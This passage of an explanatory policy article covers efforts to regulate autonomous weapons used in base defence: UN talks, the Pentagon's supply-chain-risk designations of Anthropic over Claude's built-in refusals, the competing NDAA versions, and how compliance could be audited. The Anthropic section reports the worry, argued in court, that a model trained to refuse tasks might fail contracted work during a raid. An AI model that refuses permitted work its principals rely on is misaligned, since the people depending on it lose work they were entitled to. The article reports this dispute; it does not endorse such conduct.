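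Most countries wanted more than this. Seven, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). More than 100 states favoured a new treaty, and Ukraine, which is using drones in its war, either supported a protocol or was open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument. More states probably backed this call than favoured a treaty partly because "an instrument" need not be binding.

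The convention's members decide by consensus, so a few objectors can block what the majority wants. LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the talks to prevent stricter limits. The United States also opposed binding rules, according to Yeni Şafak.

China's position is harder to place. In a 2022 working paper for the expert group, it supported banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons but described them very narrowly. Among other things, such a weapon must be impossible to stop once it has started. A gun with a supervisor and a working stop button would not fit that description. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, accuses both China and the United States of abandoning efforts to prevent the worst outcomes of AI warfare.

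UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, admitted that the conference fell short of this but said one was still possible. The experts have until 2028, which is also when the Air Force expects its new point defence career field to be operational. By then the United States may already have bought many of the weapons the experts are discussing.

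Even a binding protocol would apply only to the countries that accepted it. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Supporters could also abandon the consensus process and write a treaty among themselves, as the countries that banned anti-personnel mines did in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. An autonomous weapons treaty made this way could be strict, but it would probably leave out the armed forces that matter most. It might still affect American bases abroad, because a host country that had joined could object to a banned weapon on its soil.

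### What the UN text could mean for a base

The text that the experts finished on September 5 is the closest thing to a draft treaty. According to the Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, 128 countries agreed on the text, which was not yet public. The group works by consensus, so the United States, Russia and China could each have blocked it.

Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the experts' final report "significantly watered down". In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch and two other organisations still wanted countries to use the report's "elements for an instrument" as the basis for a protocol, which they hoped would be negotiated within a year.

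News accounts of the text don't mention base defence, so its effect on a supervised gun can only be inferred. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) describes lethal autonomous weapons almost as Directive 3000.09 does, so a drone gun in automatic mode would count as one even with a supervisor watching. If the experts' definition is similar, the gun would meet most of it.

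SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, notes that the talks are technically framed around lethal weapons. A government could therefore argue that a gun meant only for drones falls outside them because it is not lethal, although its shells can kill people. The argument would be stronger for a jammer. Directive 3000.09 avoids this dispute because it covers both lethal and non-lethal weapons.

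A treaty on autonomous weapons might still allow a supervised gun that fires only at drones. The conference's president said the coming talks would clarify which weapons countries can prohibit and which they can only regulate. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. The Red Cross wants a similar division. Under either proposal, the anti-drone gun would probably be legal with restrictions, while an autonomous sentry that chose people as targets would be illegal. The United States could therefore accept a fairly strong treaty and keep most of the automatic base defences it has the best reasons to want.

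### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to limit autonomous weapons through its terms of sale. It had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government. That September it insisted on access to the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

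In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly that AI models like Claude were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he did not rule them out forever. The government objected to a supplier setting that limit. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the Defense Department, "not a tech company".

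Much of the disagreement was about who sets the limits, not about any weapon the Pentagon was known to be using. In June an official said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. But "all lawful uses" rules out only what the law prohibits, and the requirement for human judgment is a policy the Pentagon can change. Anthropic's restriction would have stayed in place even if the Pentagon had loosened that policy.

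On February 27, President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk in early March. Anthropic was the first American company to receive that label, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told contractors not to use them in Pentagon work. Contractors may still use Claude for other customers.

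Hegseth had relied on two laws for the designations, which Anthropic challenged in two courts. On August 27 a federal judge in California set aside the designation made under section 3252 of Title 10. That law defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the judge found that a company enforcing its usage terms in good faith did not fit the definition. The judge also ruled that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

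On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on section 4713 of Title 41, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, because the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would fail to do work the contract allowed.

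The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the two laws define the risk differently. The Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions. In practice the Pentagon won, since either designation is enough to keep Claude out of its systems.

Anthropic asked the appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, that Hegseth did not give it the required notice and chance to respond, and that the designation was retaliation for its views on AI safety. On November 18, the government opposed the request, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). No decision appears to be public as of early December.

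An air base commander has good reason to share the government's worry, because people could die if the software that sorts drone tracks refused a task during a raid. Ending the contract would have removed much of that risk, but the designation also extended to other companies' work. The government can reply that if a contractor built Claude into a weapon, the weapon would have Claude's restrictions too.

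The Pentagon accepts built-in limits on weapons if it chooses them, and its Directive 3000.09 requires some. The buyers of South Korea's sentry gun likewise asked for a password and human approval. Unlike a limit that the buyer requested as part of the design, one that the supplier insists on can surprise the people who depend on the weapon. But a supplier may know its product's weaknesses better than the buyer, so the Pentagon has reason to listen to a supplier's warnings even if it rejects the supplier's terms.

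It is unclear whether Anthropic's limit would have affected a base's drone gun. The directive counts a supervised gun as autonomous, but many people use "fully autonomous" only for weapons without a supervisor. C-RAM also works without a model like Claude.

Other suppliers now have a strong reason not to ask for similar limits. The presidential memorandum of June 5 ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to restrict how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* (2026). Even if Anthropic wins in court, the Pentagon could buy from companies that accept its terms.

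### Two versions of the defence bill

Congress could write limits into the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill it passes each year. Until now, Congress has mainly required the Pentagon to report approvals, waivers and changes to the directive. Both versions of the bill for fiscal year 2027 would go further.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version is the stricter one. It would put the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, along with the senior reviews, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force. The committee would also require weapons to:

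- let operators supervise them and intervene or stop them
- have a fail-safe that allows manual control
- give their controllers enough data to monitor them
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

The Pentagon would have to keep a record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would be useful for base defence, because mistaken shootdowns are too rare to learn much from alone. One night in 2024, the USS Gettysburg hit one friendly jet over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, so counting near misses would have doubled the number of recorded incidents.

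The bill would also ban using AI or autonomous technology to launch nuclear weapons, to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgment, or to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The ban on tracking individuals could affect security at a base gate, where a patrol robot might follow a visitor by camera, though the extent would depend on any exceptions for guarding a base.

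Under the Senate version, a supervised drone gun could stay in service if it had a reliable way to stop it and kept the required records. The fire-and-forget interceptor that the Air Force wants might need an abort command. Recording a weapon's "logic" could also be difficult. A gun that fires at anything above a set speed can record the rule it applied, but software trained on thousands of pictures may be able to record little more than a confidence score.

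The committee wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, and its standard is as open to interpretation as the directive's. It would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the weapons work against an enemy that adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The House version would leave more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its policy and require procedures to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). These procedures would be useful at a base where the radar, software and gun are in different places and several people share the decision to use force.

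The House committee's version is broader than the directive in one respect. It would require new policy for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. That would clearly cover software that only recommends which drone to shoot, even if an operator approved every shot.

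Basumallik and colleagues point out a gap in the Senate version, which doesn't directly address the Pentagon's power to waive senior reviews in an emergency. They also want the Pentagon to tell Congress when a waiver lasts longer than planned. Current law requires the Pentagon to give the expected duration at the start, but a waiver for a base under attack could become permanent without Congress being told again.

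Neither version is law. The House passed its bill on July 22. A vote to begin debate on the Senate's bill failed on July 14, and the Senate has not taken it up since. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that staff from the two armed services committees are negotiating a compromise, and that any bill Congress doesn't finish by January 3, 2027, will expire.

Work would then start again under Democratic leadership, because Democrats won both chambers in November. Jack Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, and the committee's provisions largely follow a bill he introduced with Senator Chris Coons. Similar provisions could therefore return in a later bill if this year's fails, although President Trump could veto it.

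### What each route can bind

| Route | Whom it binds | What it could do | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN protocol | Countries that accept it | Ban or restrict kinds of weapons | Mostly the governments themselves |
| Act of Congress | The Pentagon, until Congress changes the law | Ban uses, require records, withhold money | Congress, its auditors and sometimes the courts |
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon, which can rewrite or waive it | Stop a weapon before development or fielding | Pentagon testers, lawyers and senior officials |
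| Supplier's terms | Customers who agree to them | Restrict one company's product | The supplier, if it can see how the customer uses it |

Compliance is hard to check because autonomy can be a software setting. An inspector can count missiles or dig up a mine, but a gun that needs human approval to fire may look the same as one that doesn't. The inspector would need the software and a record of how the crew used it.

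Good records could show when approvals were not real decisions. Suppose a base reports that each of the 90 shots in a raid was approved by a person. If the log shows that one operator approved them all in 90 seconds, that operator had an average of one second per shot, far too little to check a track. If 13 operators shared the work over two minutes, they had about 17 seconds per shot on average, and the claim is much more believable.

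Few governments would show such logs to foreign inspectors, because an enemy could use them to work out how to deceive the gun. A UN agreement would probably depend on governments' own reports. An AI model's supplier would also struggle to check how the model is used, because much military use is classified. The supplier can train the model to refuse a task without monitoring the customer, but the model's input may not show that the track it is sorting will go to a gun.

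Congress can examine secret records, and its auditors at the Government Accountability Office have begun to look at military AI. When they surveyed officials on ten AI projects, six said their teams had identified risks in using them in operations, according to KJZZ. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the responsible-AI guidelines come from a memo, not a formal department instruction. The auditors could report departures from the guidelines but could not treat them as breaches of the law.

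A survey also depends on what officials know and are willing to admit. To learn how a base's guns select targets, auditors would have to compare the logs with radar and video recordings. Congress could order such an audit without waiting for the UN or a new version of the directive. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee in January, says oversight of the department and the administration will be the top priority of the committee's Democrats.
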